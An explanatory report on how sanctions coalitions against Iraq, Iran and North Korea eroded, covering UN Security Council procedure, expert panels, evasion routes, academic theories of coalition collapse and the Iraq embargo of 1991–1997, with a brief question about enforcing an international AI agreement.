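# How Coalitions Enforcing Sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea Weakened, and Whether AI Agreements Would Fare Differently

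## What a sanctions coalition is and how it is enforced

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or technology that governments place on another state to change or contain its behaviour. A government can act alone, but a state that loses one customer can usually find another, so sanctions meant to stop a weapons programme need many governments to refuse the same trade at the same time. Those governments form a sanctions coalition. The state under sanctions is the target, and the lead state is the member that pushes hardest for sanctions and does the most to keep the other members together. In the long campaigns against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the lead state was the United States.

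Members of a sanctions coalition lose money by refusing to trade with the target. They give up cheap oil, export contracts and sometimes the repayment of old debts, and may have to do so for decades if the target holds out. Enforcement fatigue is a decline over time in their willingness to bear these losses, as distinct from a change in their alliances or aims. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a government that has changed sides can also complain about the costs.

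### Who makes sanctions binding

The widest sanctions coalitions are formed through the UN Security Council, which has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that serve two-year terms. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists and may then order measures short of force, including a partial or complete halt to economic relations. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, and Boon (2014), in *Terminating Security Council Sanctions*, cites the argument that states may even breach their treaties to do so. In law, one resolution therefore enrols almost every country, including those that never wanted to join. A country that faces "special economic problems" from enforcing the measures has a right to consult the Council under Article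 50, but the article does not entitle it to money.

A sanctions resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking the resolution (Galbraith 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). Procedural matters also need nine votes, but nobody can veto them.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a decision on sanctions but not a procedural one. In June 2026, China and Russia objected to holding a meeting on the Iran sanctions. Eleven members voted for the meeting, those two voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The meeting went ahead because the agenda is a procedural matter. On 17 September the Council voted on whether to extend the mandate of the experts who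 monitor those sanctions. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports the same tally, but this time the two votes against were vetoes, so the draft resolution failed.

### Who carries them out and who watches

The UN has no customs service or bank, so each government has to turn a resolution into domestic law, which customs officers, port authorities, bank staff, prosecutors and judges then apply. But some courts may refuse to uphold sanctions against a listed person who cannot get a full hearing. Boon points to the 2013 *Kadi* case, in which the European Court of Justice insisted on effective judicial protection for people named on a UN list.

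The Council creates a sanctions committee for each set of sanctions, and all fifteen Council members sit on it. The committee keeps the list of sanctioned people and firms, considers requests for exemptions and receives reports of violations. It decides by consensus, so any member, permanent or not, can hold up a decision. The committees' work also depends on how well Council members are cooperating in general. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that members had still not agreed who would lead the committees that year.

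Committees in New York were poor at detecting what happened at distant ports and airstrips, so in the mid-1990s the Council began to appoint panels of experts, small groups of independent investigators who report to a committee. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) dates the first modern body of this kind to 1995, for the arms embargo on Rwanda, so the sanctions on Iraq began before any such panel existed. The panels became famous in March 2000, when one on Angola named sitting heads of state among those who had helped a rebel movement evade sanctions. As of June 2024, ten of the 14 UN sanctions regimes had expert support.

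These investigators have limited power. They are consultants, usually on one-year contracts, and they cannot compel anyone to hand over a document. In 2016 the panel on North Korea reported that about 40% of its requests to governments had gone unanswered. A panel can recommend that the committee add a firm or ship to the list, but the committee decides, and its members may include the government whose firm the panel caught violating sanctions.

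### UN, national and secondary sanctions

UN sanctions bind every member state. National sanctions bind only the citizens, companies and banks of the state that imposes them, and anyone doing business on its territory. European Union (EU) sanctions work the same way across the EU's member countries.

Secondary sanctions are penalties that a state threatens against foreign firms for trade with the target that its own law does not otherwise govern. A US ban on American refiners buying a target's oil is a national sanction, while a US warning that an Asian refiner will lose access to American banks if it buys the oil is a secondary one. The Asian refiner may have broken no law at home, but it has to choose between the two markets, and most large companies readily choose the American one. Secondary sanctions need no vote in the Security Council, so Russia and China cannot veto them, though the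 governments whose firms are threatened often object that a foreign government is making law for them.

The three campaigns drew on these kinds in different proportions, most clearly in the case of oil. The UN banned Iraq's oil exports. It never banned Iran's crude exports, and the bans that mattered came from American and European law. The UN limits how much oil North Korea may import.

### Measures that expire and measures that do not

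Some sanctions end on a fixed date unless the Council renews them, and others continue until the Council votes to lift them. Boon found that a twelve-month term is the most common, especially for sanctions over civil wars. The sanctions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo are typical. *What's In Blue*, Security Council Report's bulletin on the Council's work, announced a vote on extending them to 1 July 2026. Sanctions over terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons have tended to be open-ended. In an intermediate form, which first appeared in the resolutions on North Korea, the Council sets no end date but commits itself to review the measures.

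The permanent members have long argued about whether sanctions should have time limits. The United States and Britain worried that a time limit would weaken their leverage, because a target might expect to get away with doing less than the resolution required. Opponents of time limits also feared that every renewal would expose the sanctions to a veto. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend the measures if the target failed to comply.

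If lifting sanctions takes a new Security Council resolution, one permanent member can keep them in place by voting against it, however many other members want them gone. This is called the reverse veto. Sarah Graham-Brown described it in 1995 in MERIP, a magazine on the Middle East, when France and Russia wanted to ease the embargo on Iraq and the United States and Britain did not. The resolutions on Iraq were ambiguous about what the country had to do, so each permanent member could decide for itself whether Iraq had done it. Galbraith notes that members are also wary of passing a resolution that is hard to undo. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a related worry, that lifted sanctions might prove impossible to restore, so they created a procedure called snapback, under which UN sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

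The reverse veto has two gaps. First, the expert panels that monitor sanctions usually need a new mandate every year, even where the sanctions have no end date, and Kapoor confirms that a permanent member can veto the renewal. A permanent member that cannot get sanctions lifted can therefore still get rid of the people who report violations, as Russia did over North Korea in 2024 and Russia and China did over Iran in the September 2026 vote. Second, a government that cannot get sanctions lifted still controls its own customs officers, so it can choose not to enforce the sanctions at its border.

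### One cargo of oil

Suppose a tanker loads a million barrels of crude in the target state, even though sanctions forbid the sale. If oil sells for $70 a barrel and the seller offers it at $60, the refiner who buys it saves $10 million on one voyage. Everyone who could stop the cargo has to counter that incentive.

The coalition has no one at the port where a tanker loads sanctioned oil. The UN Security Council can authorise warships to stop traffic, as it did against Iraq in 1990, but this is rare, so the tanker usually sails. It still needs a flag, an insurer and an owner. The country that registers the ship can remove it from its register, and an insurer can cancel its cover, after which many ports will turn it away. Enforcement fails if the owner hides behind a shell company, moves the ship to a registry that does no checks and buys insurance that would never pay out. Tankers that operate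 this way make up the shadow fleet.

At sea, the crew can switch off the transponder that broadcasts the ship's position, pump the cargo into a second tanker and obtain papers that name another country as the cargo's origin. A coastal state can inspect ships in its ports and, within limits, in its own waters. On the high seas, it generally needs the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies.

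When the oil reaches a port, a customs officer looks at the certificate of origin. A laboratory can often tell one country's crude from another's, but someone has to order the test. The officer may be careless or corrupt, or may understand that the government would rather not know. This last case is most likely in a frontline state, which is a neighbour or close trading partner of the target and loses the most from enforcing the sanctions.

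The refiner also has to pay, and a payment in dollars usually passes through a bank in the United States, which checks the names against its lists and can freeze the money. This makes banks the most effective point of enforcement, but the parties can avoid these checks by paying in another currency through a small bank with no American business, or by bartering. Banks may also refuse transactions that the sanctions allow, such as a payment for medicine, because they fear penalties or cost. This is called over-compliance.

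Once the refinery has processed the oil, the authorities can only punish those involved. To fine the refiner, a prosecutor has to bring a case and a court has to convict. If the authorities catch one such cargo in ten, the fine must exceed a hundred million dollars for the refiner to expect a loss on the trade. A panel of experts may trace the voyage from satellite images and shipping records. The committee may then list the tanker if no member objects, but the ship may have a new name by then.

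### Two kinds of erosion

A government can weaken enforcement at any of these points without repealing anything. Formal erosion occurs when the legal measures are lifted or lapse, and it can be traced in the Council's voting record. Practical erosion occurs when the measures remain law but trade resumes, and it can be traced in tanker movements, customs figures and the discount on the target's oil. Backsliding occurs when a government that had joined the sanctions openly or tacitly stops enforcing them. Sanctions-busting is trade, by firms or states, that profits from the restrictions others observe, such as buying the target's oil at a discount. The term applies whether or not the buyer's government ever enforced the sanctions.

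Iran's case is hard to fit into this distinction because governments disagree about whether the sanctions are still law. The UN Secretariat treats them as back in force since September 2025. Most members of the Security Council also consider them binding and see China and Russia as defying them, while those two governments hold that the sanctions have expired. In the nine months after September 2025, the Iran committee held no meetings and received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. Each time, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), China and Russia apparently wrote that they did not recognise the committee and did not consider themselves bound.

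Erosion of a coalition is also different from failure of its policy. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017, so the policy failed even though the coalition formally held together and the Council was still adopting each new round of sanctions unanimously. In Iraq, the coalition had been weakening for years by 2003, yet the inspectors who searched the country after the American-led invasion found no stockpiles of the weapons that the Council had ordered Iraq to destroy. How much credit the sanctions deserve for that is disputed, and Graham-Brown had already warned that success was hard to judge because the leading states wanted different things from the sanctions.

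### The three campaigns

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. When the war to expel Iraq ended in 1991, the Council kept the embargo and added new demands in resolution 687, chiefly the destruction and long-term monitoring of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. It lifted the general trade embargo in 2003, after the US-led invasion removed Iraq's government. According to *Sanctions committees*, from Algeria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a committee created in November 2003 keeps the list of persons and entities still under the Iraq sanctions.

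From 2006 to 2010, the Council passed a series of resolutions requiring Iran to stop enriching uranium and cooperate with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN restricted nuclear and missile goods, arms and the assets of listed people, and the United States and Europe added much heavier measures on oil and banking. The UN sanctions ended under the 2015 agreement and, in the view of most Council members, returned in September 2025. A year later, the agency referred Iran to the Council for the first time in two decades, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). After the expert panel was vetoed that same month, the United States began to press for a replacement, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

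The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and demanded that it abandon its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The first sanctions covered arms, weapons-related goods and luxuries. In 2016 and 2017 the Council also banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and capped oil imports. All of these sanctions remain in force, but no UN panel has monitored them since Russia's veto in 2024. In the General Assembly debate that followed the veto, China argued that sanctions should not be "carved in stone" (Global Issues, *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel*, 2024).

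An international agreement to limit the development of AI would depend on the same kind of refusal. If a state broke the agreement, the others would have to deny it advanced chips, finance or services, perhaps for years, while their own companies lost the sales. The commercial and strategic value of AI might make such a coalition weaken sooner than the ones against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, or it might give members more reason to keep enforcing the agreement.

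## Why coalitions weaken: theories and statistical tests

In January 1980, President Jimmy Carter restricted American grain sales to the Soviet Union to punish it for invading Afghanistan. Eight days later the other main exporters (Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina) promised to limit their own sales and not to exploit the embargo. All of them thought they would be better off if the Soviet Union were punished for the invasion.

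*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) describes how the promise failed. Within days, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% more than the market price for its grain. Argentina had been the most reluctant of the exporters and had joined because it believed the others would. Its agriculture minister then said it would not take part, and in April it signed a five-year contract guaranteeing the Soviet Union grain. Australia and then Canada began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned on ending the embargo, lifted it three months after taking office.

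Argentina left the grain embargo against the Soviet Union because it could sell its grain at a good price. Fatigue doesn't describe this well, since the embargo had not yet cost Argentina much. Australia and Canada then had their own reason to leave, because the Soviet Union was getting grain anyway.

### Contagion, bargaining and enforcement

The political scientist Lisa Martin described the general mechanism, which she called a contagion effect, in her 1992 book *Coercive Cooperation*. The more states take part in sanctions, the more each additional state gains by joining. If only one exporter refuses to sell, the buyer can go elsewhere, but once the last exporter joins, the buyer may have no supplier left. Each departure likewise gives the remaining members less reason to stay. Drezner concludes that a coalition can look imposing while each member's support is "wafer-thin".

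States also join coalitions for different reasons. In *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, Walentek summarises three that Martin set out. Some governments join because their interests coincide, some because each will act if the others do, and some because a powerful state forces them to. A government that joined under pressure presumably stays only as long as the pressure lasts.

Agreeing on sanctions and keeping to them are separate problems. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that almost every attempt at cooperation between states starts with bargaining over the terms and then moves to enforcement, when each side has reasons to cheat. He models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Players who expect to meet many more times can deter cheating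 by threatening to retaliate. Fearon's new point was that this expectation also makes them bargain harder over the terms, because they will have to live with the result. The permanent members' long dispute over time limits on UN sanctions fits this pattern well.

However, retaliation works badly inside a sanctions coalition. Drezner pointed out that members may threaten to punish a defector, but once it has left, they have little reason to bear the cost of a second set of sanctions. He therefore thought that only inducements could stop governments from leaving. Secondary sanctions partly solve this problem, because the lead state can impose them alone.

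Drezner also separates sanctions-busting, a term he reserves for private traders, from backsliding by governments, because the remedies differ. Inspectors and customs officers can make smuggling harder. The Security Council tried this around Serbia in the 1990s, although by one report more than a thousand loaded trucks still passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. Preventing backsliding requires assuring governments that are considering leaving the coalition that the others will stay.

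Smuggling can also lead to backsliding. It strengthens businesses outside the state's control, and a government that cannot stop the trade comes under pressure to legalise and tax it. Exporters who lost business add to the pressure, and as the years pass they can argue that the sanctions have not changed the target's behaviour.

### Drezner's test

Statistical studies of sanctions had found either that broad coalitions did no better than states acting alone or that they did worse. Drezner tested three possible reasons for this on the standard dataset at the time, which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott had compiled for the years 1914 to 1990. They scored cooperation with the lead state from 1 (none) to 4 (significant). Of the 110 episodes tallied, 61 had no cooperation and only ten had the top score. An international organisation had called for or enforced the sanctions in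 24 of the relevant episodes.

One possible reason was that states form coalitions over the hardest disputes, in which the target will never give way. If so, cooperation should be associated with territorial disputes, hostile relations and long sanctions episodes, but Drezner found no significant link between cooperation and any of the three. Another possible reason was that a coalition held together by a principle, such as respect for borders, cannot compromise with the target. If so, sanctions over violated sovereignty should last longer than others, but they did not.

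Enforcement was the remaining explanation. Drezner reasoned that an international organisation can hold a coalition together, so cooperation should produce concessions when an organisation backs the sanctions but not otherwise. His main regression has 110 observations and two measures of the outcome: how far the target met the demand, and how large its concession was.

| Factor | Success in meeting the demand | Size of the concession |
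|---|---|---|
| International cooperation | −0.557 (significant at 1%) | −0.594 (significant at 1%) |
| Cooperation combined with an organisation's backing | +0.779 (p = .065) | +0.915 (significant at 5%) |
| An organisation's backing by itself | −1.280 (not significant) | −1.396 (not significant) |

More cooperation went with less success when no organisation was involved, but with more success when one was, since the positive coefficient in the second row outweighs the negative one in the first. The p-value of .065 means that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 6.5% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit.

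Drezner's estimates support his warning about coalitions without an organisation more firmly than his claim that coalitions with one are significantly more effective than unilateral sanctions. On the success measure, the coefficients sum to −0.56 for a lead state acting alone, −2.23 for a broad coalition without an organisation and −0.39 for a broad coalition with an organisation's backing. The backed coalition therefore scores far better than the unbacked one but hardly better than the lead state alone. Its lead over unilateral sanctions is somewhat wider on concession size, at −0.11 against −0.59.

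Drezner then checked whether smuggling could explain the failures. If it could, broad coalitions without an organisation should have hurt the target no more than a single state did. But the target's average loss rose from about 1% of national income with no cooperation to 3.6% with significant cooperation, and an organisation's backing made little difference to the loss. Targets of coalitions without an organisation therefore conceded less even though they lost more. Drezner infers that they were waiting for the coalition to break up, and concludes that a small, sturdy coalition is better than a large, fragile one.

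This is indirect evidence, because the regression contains no measure of backsliding. Drezner notes that the cooperation score records what states committed to at the start. The grain embargo gets a fairly high score, although every exporter abandoned it. The data therefore cannot show when members stopped enforcing sanctions, or whether they stopped because of cost, a better offer or a change of alliance. The data also end in 1990, when the Security Council imposed its embargo on Iraq, so they provide almost no evidence about long UN campaigns against weapons programmes.

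Later data have also weakened the claim that cooperation without an organisation backfires. Walentek reports that in 2009 Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a much larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, which then had 888 cases. They found that multilateral sanctions were on average more effective than unilateral ones, especially in disputes over security. An organisation still helped when the coalition had several demands at once. Drezner may well be right about how coalitions unravel, but he seems to overestimate how much harm a coalition does without an organisation's support.

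### Which organisations hold their members

Drezner argues that an organisation might keep governments from leaving a coalition because it can channel payments to those who lose most, gives members a regular place to reassure each other, and offers leaders an excuse at home. In the 1993–94 crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme, for example, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without UN backing, partly because of embarrassing financial links between Japanese political parties and an association of Korean residents. A UN decision would have made it easier to resist that lobby. A government that leaves also damages the organisation, which it may need for other purposes.

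The UN has done badly when researchers look at trade, although these arguments ought to apply to it. Bryan Early's Cato Unbound essay *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* describes a study he carried out with Robert Spice of 164 sanctions episodes from 1950 to 2002. They examined which outside states increased their trade with the target in ways that undermined the sanctions. Members of the EU and the Arab League did this far less when their own organisation had imposed sanctions. UN sanctions had no such effect on UN members.

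Early and Spice think that a small organisation can watch its members more closely and can afford to compensate the few who lose most. But they also say that members of a small organisation are more likely to agree about the target already, which could explain much of their result. If the EU imposes sanctions only when its members want them, those members will trade less with the target regardless of how the EU monitors them. The UN also binds governments that never wanted the sanctions, so it has more potential defectors from the start.

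The finding need not contradict Drezner's, because he measured the target's concessions, while Early and Spice measured other countries' trade with the target. A UN resolution may persuade a target that the coalition will last, or make the lead state's pressure more legitimate, even if many members keep trading with the target. But the sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea partly aimed to keep goods and money from weapons programmes, so leakage itself matters in those cases.

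Walentek asked how a lead state first finds partners. In his model, a state gives up *c* when it cooperates and gains *b* when its partner does. Cooperation can last when *w*, the chance that the two will meet again, is at least *c/b*. If *c* is 3 and *b* is 10, for instance, the chance must be at least 30%. The same formula applies to reputation, except that *w* is then the chance that a state knows its partner's past conduct.

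Walentek tested this on 145 cases in which a lead state had threatened sanctions through an international organisation. In the simplest regression, each additional year the lead state had belonged to the organisation raised the odds of multilateral sanctions by about 4%. When he added past conduct, the odds were about four times as high for lead states with a strong record of commitment to sanctions as for those with a weak one. A reputation for maintaining sanctions evidently helps a lead state to recruit others, but Walentek measured only whether more than one state took part, not how long those states kept enforcing the sanctions.

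### Governments and their own companies

A government that stays in a coalition still has to make its own companies comply. In *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, Bapat and Kwon (2014) model a government that must decide whether to enforce sanctions it has announced. Enforcement may cause its firms to lose the target's market to foreign competitors, so the government often has a reason not to enforce. They conclude that sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sanctioning country's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market.

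Suppose the target imports $10 billion of machinery a year. If the sanctioning country's firms supply $500 million of it, their government can enforce a ban at little cost, but the target will soon find another supplier. If they supply $9 billion, a ban would badly damage the target, but the firms would lose so much that their government would be tempted not to enforce it. At $4 billion, the loss may be large enough to hurt the target and small enough for the government to accept.

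Bapat and Kwon also find that governments tend to impose sanctions only when conditions do not favour success, probably because a target facing a credible ban has reason to concede when threatened. Studies that examine only imposed sanctions therefore use a sample biased towards cases where success was unlikely.

Governments can also protect their companies while the coalition is still negotiating. Wei (2023) recounts in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* that when the United States and its allies sanctioned Russia in 2022, they initially exempted Belgium's imports of Russian diamonds, France's imports of uranium and Italy's exports of luxury goods. Each exemption reduced a member's losses from staying in the coalition but weakened the embargo. Germany rejected an oil embargo in April but dropped its opposition a month later. Wei also finds that lead states are less willing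 to form a coalition with governments whose foreign policies differ more from their own, and more willing if a partner would add a lot of pressure.

Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, argue that companies' losses from sanctions may end quite soon. They tested six predictions of a standard model in which the sanctioning state and the target bargain while both bear costs, and found almost no support for any of them. For example, the model implies that a sanctioning state should do better when it cares more about the issue, but threats over international security were less likely to succeed than other threats.

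Morgan and Kobayashi argue that economists and political scientists have counted the costs of sanctions wrongly. Sanctions that stop $3 million of trade a year do not keep costing $3 million every year until someone gives in, because firms on both sides find new customers, change their products or close down. After that, the sanctions may hardly matter to them. If the government does not investigate and prosecute violations, firms may not even need to adjust. Morgan and Kobayashi's test counts against the bargaining model but does not test this explanation, which remains a conjecture.

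Other research gives it some support on the costs to the states imposing sanctions, which matter most for fatigue. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, reviewed the recent literature and concluded that these costs are usually small and short-lived. Studies of French and German firms support this conclusion. However, the 2014 sanctions on Russia had very different effects on the countries imposing them, even within the EU, and a frontline state can lose far more than the average member.

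This makes simple fatigue a less likely explanation than it sounds. If exporters adjust, the burden of enforcement should get lighter with time, whereas Drezner expected pressure from exporters to grow. Both views could be partly right, because the losses from giving up old business fade while new business with the target would still be profitable. A refiner that replaced the target's oil years ago can still save money by buying it at a discount. In that case, a coalition may weaken because its members want the new business, even if few of them are tired of enforcing the sanctions.

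### What the length of sanctions measures

Other researchers have studied how long sanctions last, usually with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that sanctions will end in a given period if they have lasted until then. *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (McGillivray and Stam, 2004) applied such a model to 47 sanctions events with 272 observations. Sanctions were much more likely to end after a change of leader in a nondemocratic state, whether that state was imposing the sanctions or subject to them, but a change of leader in a democracy made no difference. McGillivray and Stam attribute this to the supporters on whom leaders depend, since a new autocrat may answer to a different group from the old one.

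According to a literature review by David Wilbourne, a student at American University, Sean Bolks and Dina Al-Sowayel argued in a 2000 study that autocracies resist sanctions better, so sanctions episodes against them last longer. *Do sanction types affect the duration of economic sanctions?*, a study of the same threat and imposition data that Bapat and Morgan used, found that cutting foreign aid makes targets give in sooner, but the advantage fades as they adjust. Krustev and Morgan (2011) conclude in *Ending Economic Coercion* that neither of the usual explanations covers all cases, because bargaining between states cannot explain very long episodes and changes in ruling coalitions cannot explain very short ones.

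The Global Sanctions Data Base is now the largest collection of cases, with 1,547 from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr and colleagues report that most sanctions end soon but a few last for decades, and that 5.4% of those begun in the 1950s are still in place. Among sanctions that have ended, those begun in the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for those begun in the 2010s. Part of this difference arises because sanctions begun in the 2010s could be included in the average only if they ended quickly.

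Sanctions can end because the target complies or because the states imposing them give up, and the average duration of sanctions combines both cases. Felbermayr and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Caetano and others that separated them. Trade and travel sanctions were more likely than other kinds to end with the sanctioning side giving up. Financial and military sanctions were more likely than trade sanctions to end in compliance. The result for trade sanctions fits the idea that members leave coalitions when they can profit from doing so.

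Even this improved measure records only formal erosion. A dataset that counts from the first resolution to the last would record the trade embargo on Iraq as lasting nearly thirteen years, although its enforcement had been weakening for much of that time. The sanctions on North Korea would appear even more durable, although UN monitoring of them ended in 2024. The reverse veto makes the problem worse, because sanctions may last only because the Council is deadlocked over ending them.

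### The participation condition

The studies above suggest five quantities that decide whether a government keeps enforcing sanctions. The inequality below combines them. It is a summary, and none of these authors states it in this form. A government stays in the coalition while

**security benefit + cost of breaking a commitment + expected penalty + compensation ≥ trade forgone.**

The security benefit is only what the government gains from its own participation. If the sanctions would contain the target equally well without that government, the benefit is close to zero, however much the government fears the target, because other members' enforcement would protect it anyway. The contagion effect works through this benefit, because a member's own enforcement achieves more when others are enforcing too.

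A government that breaks a commitment loses some of its partners' trust and damages an organisation it may value. The expected penalty is the chance that the lead state will punish the government or its firms, multiplied by the size of the punishment. Compensation can be money, cheap oil, debt relief or an exemption for an important industry. It is simpler, though, to count an exemption as a reduction in the trade forgone. The trade forgone is the profit the country gives up, which is much less than the value of the goods if its companies can sell them elsewhere.

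In these terms, enforcement fatigue makes a government give more weight to the same trade loss. A change of alliance reduces the security benefit, since a government that now sees the target as a friend gains nothing from containing it. A better offer from the target increases the trade a government gives up by enforcing sanctions. All three can lead a government to vote the same way in the Security Council or to leave its border open to sanctioned trade.

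The condition also helps to explain why practical erosion so often comes before formal erosion. A government that announces its departure faces the full consequences of breaking its commitment, including any penalty. One that quietly stops inspecting trucks faces them only if someone notices and can prove that it was deliberate. It can make most of the same profit with much less risk, so many governments will stop enforcing sanctions long before they would be willing to leave the coalition.

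### How one exit triggers others

A hypothetical coalition of five states shows how the contagion effect works. The numbers are invented, and each unit could stand for $100 million a year. Each state gets a security benefit of 2 for every *other* member that is still enforcing. The cost of breaking its commitment and the expected penalty total 3, and no state receives compensation. When all five enforce, staying is therefore worth 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 to each member.

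The states forgo different amounts of trade: 11 for State 1, 10 for State 2, 8 for State 3, 6 for State 4 and 4 for State 5, the lead state. None of these exceeds 11, so all five stay. The target then offers State 1 a better price, which raises the trade it forgoes from 11 to 13.

| State | Other members still enforcing | Value of staying | Trade forgone | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| State 1 | 4 | 11 | 13 | Leaves |
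| State 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | Leaves |
| State 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 | Leaves |
| State 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Leaves |
| State 5 (lead state) | 0 | 3 | 4 | Leaves |

The target made one offer to one country, and the whole coalition collapsed. States 2 to 5 left because earlier departures had made enforcement less useful. They received no better price, and their trade losses did not grow. If the security benefit had stayed at 8 regardless of how many others took part, only State 1 would have left.

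The lead state could have kept everyone in the coalition by paying State 1 compensation of 2. Even after State 1 had left, a payment of 1 to State 2 would have kept the remaining four together, although State 1 would still have been trading with the target. A stronger organisation could have kept everyone in without payments. If every member had stood to lose 2 more in trust by leaving, staying would have been worth 13 to State 1, just enough for it to refuse the offer.

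In practice, if State 2 expects State 1 to leave, it may leave first to get the better price, because the first seller to break an embargo has the least competition. This is why Drezner emphasises reassurance, since a rumour that a state will leave can do nearly as much damage as its actual departure. The numbers also leave out the fall in the target's offers as more sellers return, which would slow the later exits and might stop them.

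Rebuilding the coalition is also much harder than keeping it. Suppose the target withdraws its offer and State 1's forgone trade falls back to 11. All five states would again be willing to enforce if the others did, but a state that starts alone gains only 3, or less if it no longer has a commitment to break. Even the lead state would forgo trade worth 4, which is more than it would gain, so no state goes first. Snapback can restore the legal obligation to enforce sanctions on Iran, but not each government's belief that the others will enforce them.

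## Iraq: how France, Russia and China moved away from enforcement, 1991–2003

In August 1990, thirteen of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, China and France, voted to ban nearly all trade with Iraq, and none voted against. Seven years later, China, France and Russia declined to support even a threat to bar certain Iraqi officials from travelling abroad. Yet none of the three ever vetoed a resolution on the embargo, and the Council kept it in force until after the United States overthrew Iraq's government.

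| Date | Resolution | Main content | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| August 1990 | 661 | Trade embargo | 13 | 0 | Cuba, Yemen |
| April 1991 | 687 | Ceasefire terms; embargo continues | 12 | 1 (Cuba) | Ecuador, Yemen |
| October 1997 | 1134 | Threat of a travel ban | 10 | 0 | China, Egypt, France, Kenya, Russia |
| November 1997 | 1137 | Travel ban | 15 | 0 | None |
| December 1999 | 1284 | New inspectors; terms for suspending sanctions | 11 | 0 | China, France, Malaysia, Russia |
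| May 2002 | 1409 | Fewer limits on civilian imports | 15 | 0 | None |
| November 2002 | 1441 | Tougher inspections | 15 | 0 | None |

### What Iraq had to do

The quarrel began with two paragraphs of resolution 687, which Graham-Brown described in a 1995 MERIP article. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on Iraq's imports every 60 days in light of Iraq's general conduct, including its compliance with "all relevant resolutions". Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraq's exports, which meant oil, would simply lapse once a war compensation fund existed and Iraq had met the demands on its weapons.

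Russia, France and China read paragraph 22 of resolution 687 as a promise that Iraq could export oil again if it disarmed. The United States and Britain wanted the bans on both imports and exports to stay until Iraq had complied with every relevant resolution. In their view, these included resolution 688, which concerns Iraq's treatment of its own people and contains no test of compliance. American officials said they doubted that the Iraqi government could stop repressing its people and survive. On that view, Iraq could not get the sanctions lifted without a change of government.

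For two years Iraq refused to accept permanent monitoring of its weapons industry, and gave in only in November 1993. Russia and France proposed that the Security Council issue a statement acknowledging this. Lopez and Cortright (2004), two American sanctions scholars writing in *Foreign Affairs*, recount that the United States and Britain blocked even that. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN inspectors (the Special Commission, or UNSCOM), had encouraged Iraq to expect some sanctions relief for partial compliance, but now had to tell the Iraqis that they would get full relief or none.

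### From lobbying to abstention, 1994–1997

Iraq had meanwhile stopped discussing limited oil sales and begun to press for an end to the embargo. Russia backed this demand. In November 1994, after Russian diplomacy, Iraq recognised Kuwait's border, though its troops had moved towards it only a month earlier. France reopened low-level diplomatic relations with Iraq in January 1995. France and Russia were already discussing terms for exploring new oil fields in southern Iraq.

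The United States and Britain responded with an exemption. In April 1995 the Council passed resolution 986, which allowed Iraq to sell oil and spend the money on food and medicine under UN control. Graham-Brown argued in MERIP in 2000 that its main purpose was to head off a call to lift the sanctions altogether. Iraq held out for better terms, so the first oil did not leave until December 1996.

In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said in a speech at Georgetown University that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. The country leading the coalition was now openly at odds with paragraph 22 as Russia, France and China understood it.

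In October 1997, China, France and Russia were among five Security Council members that abstained on resolution 1134, which dealt with the inspections. Iraq had blocked inspectors from several sites, and an Iraqi aboard a UN helicopter had manhandled an inspector who was trying to take photographs. The resolution only threatened a travel ban on the officials responsible, to begin the following April if they kept obstructing the inspectors, and it exempted diplomats (United Nations, 1997). It also postponed the regular reviews of the sanctions for six months. Egypt's ambassador complained that the text left out the progress the inspectors had reported and that the Council had never defined the end goal of the inspections.

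Within days Iraq announced conditions for any cooperation with the inspectors. The Council responded on 12 November by unanimously adopting *Security Council resolution 1137 (1997)*, which imposed the travel ban. China, France and Russia were evidently still willing to punish an open breach, but they would not tighten the sanctions over a dispute in which they thought Iraq was partly right.

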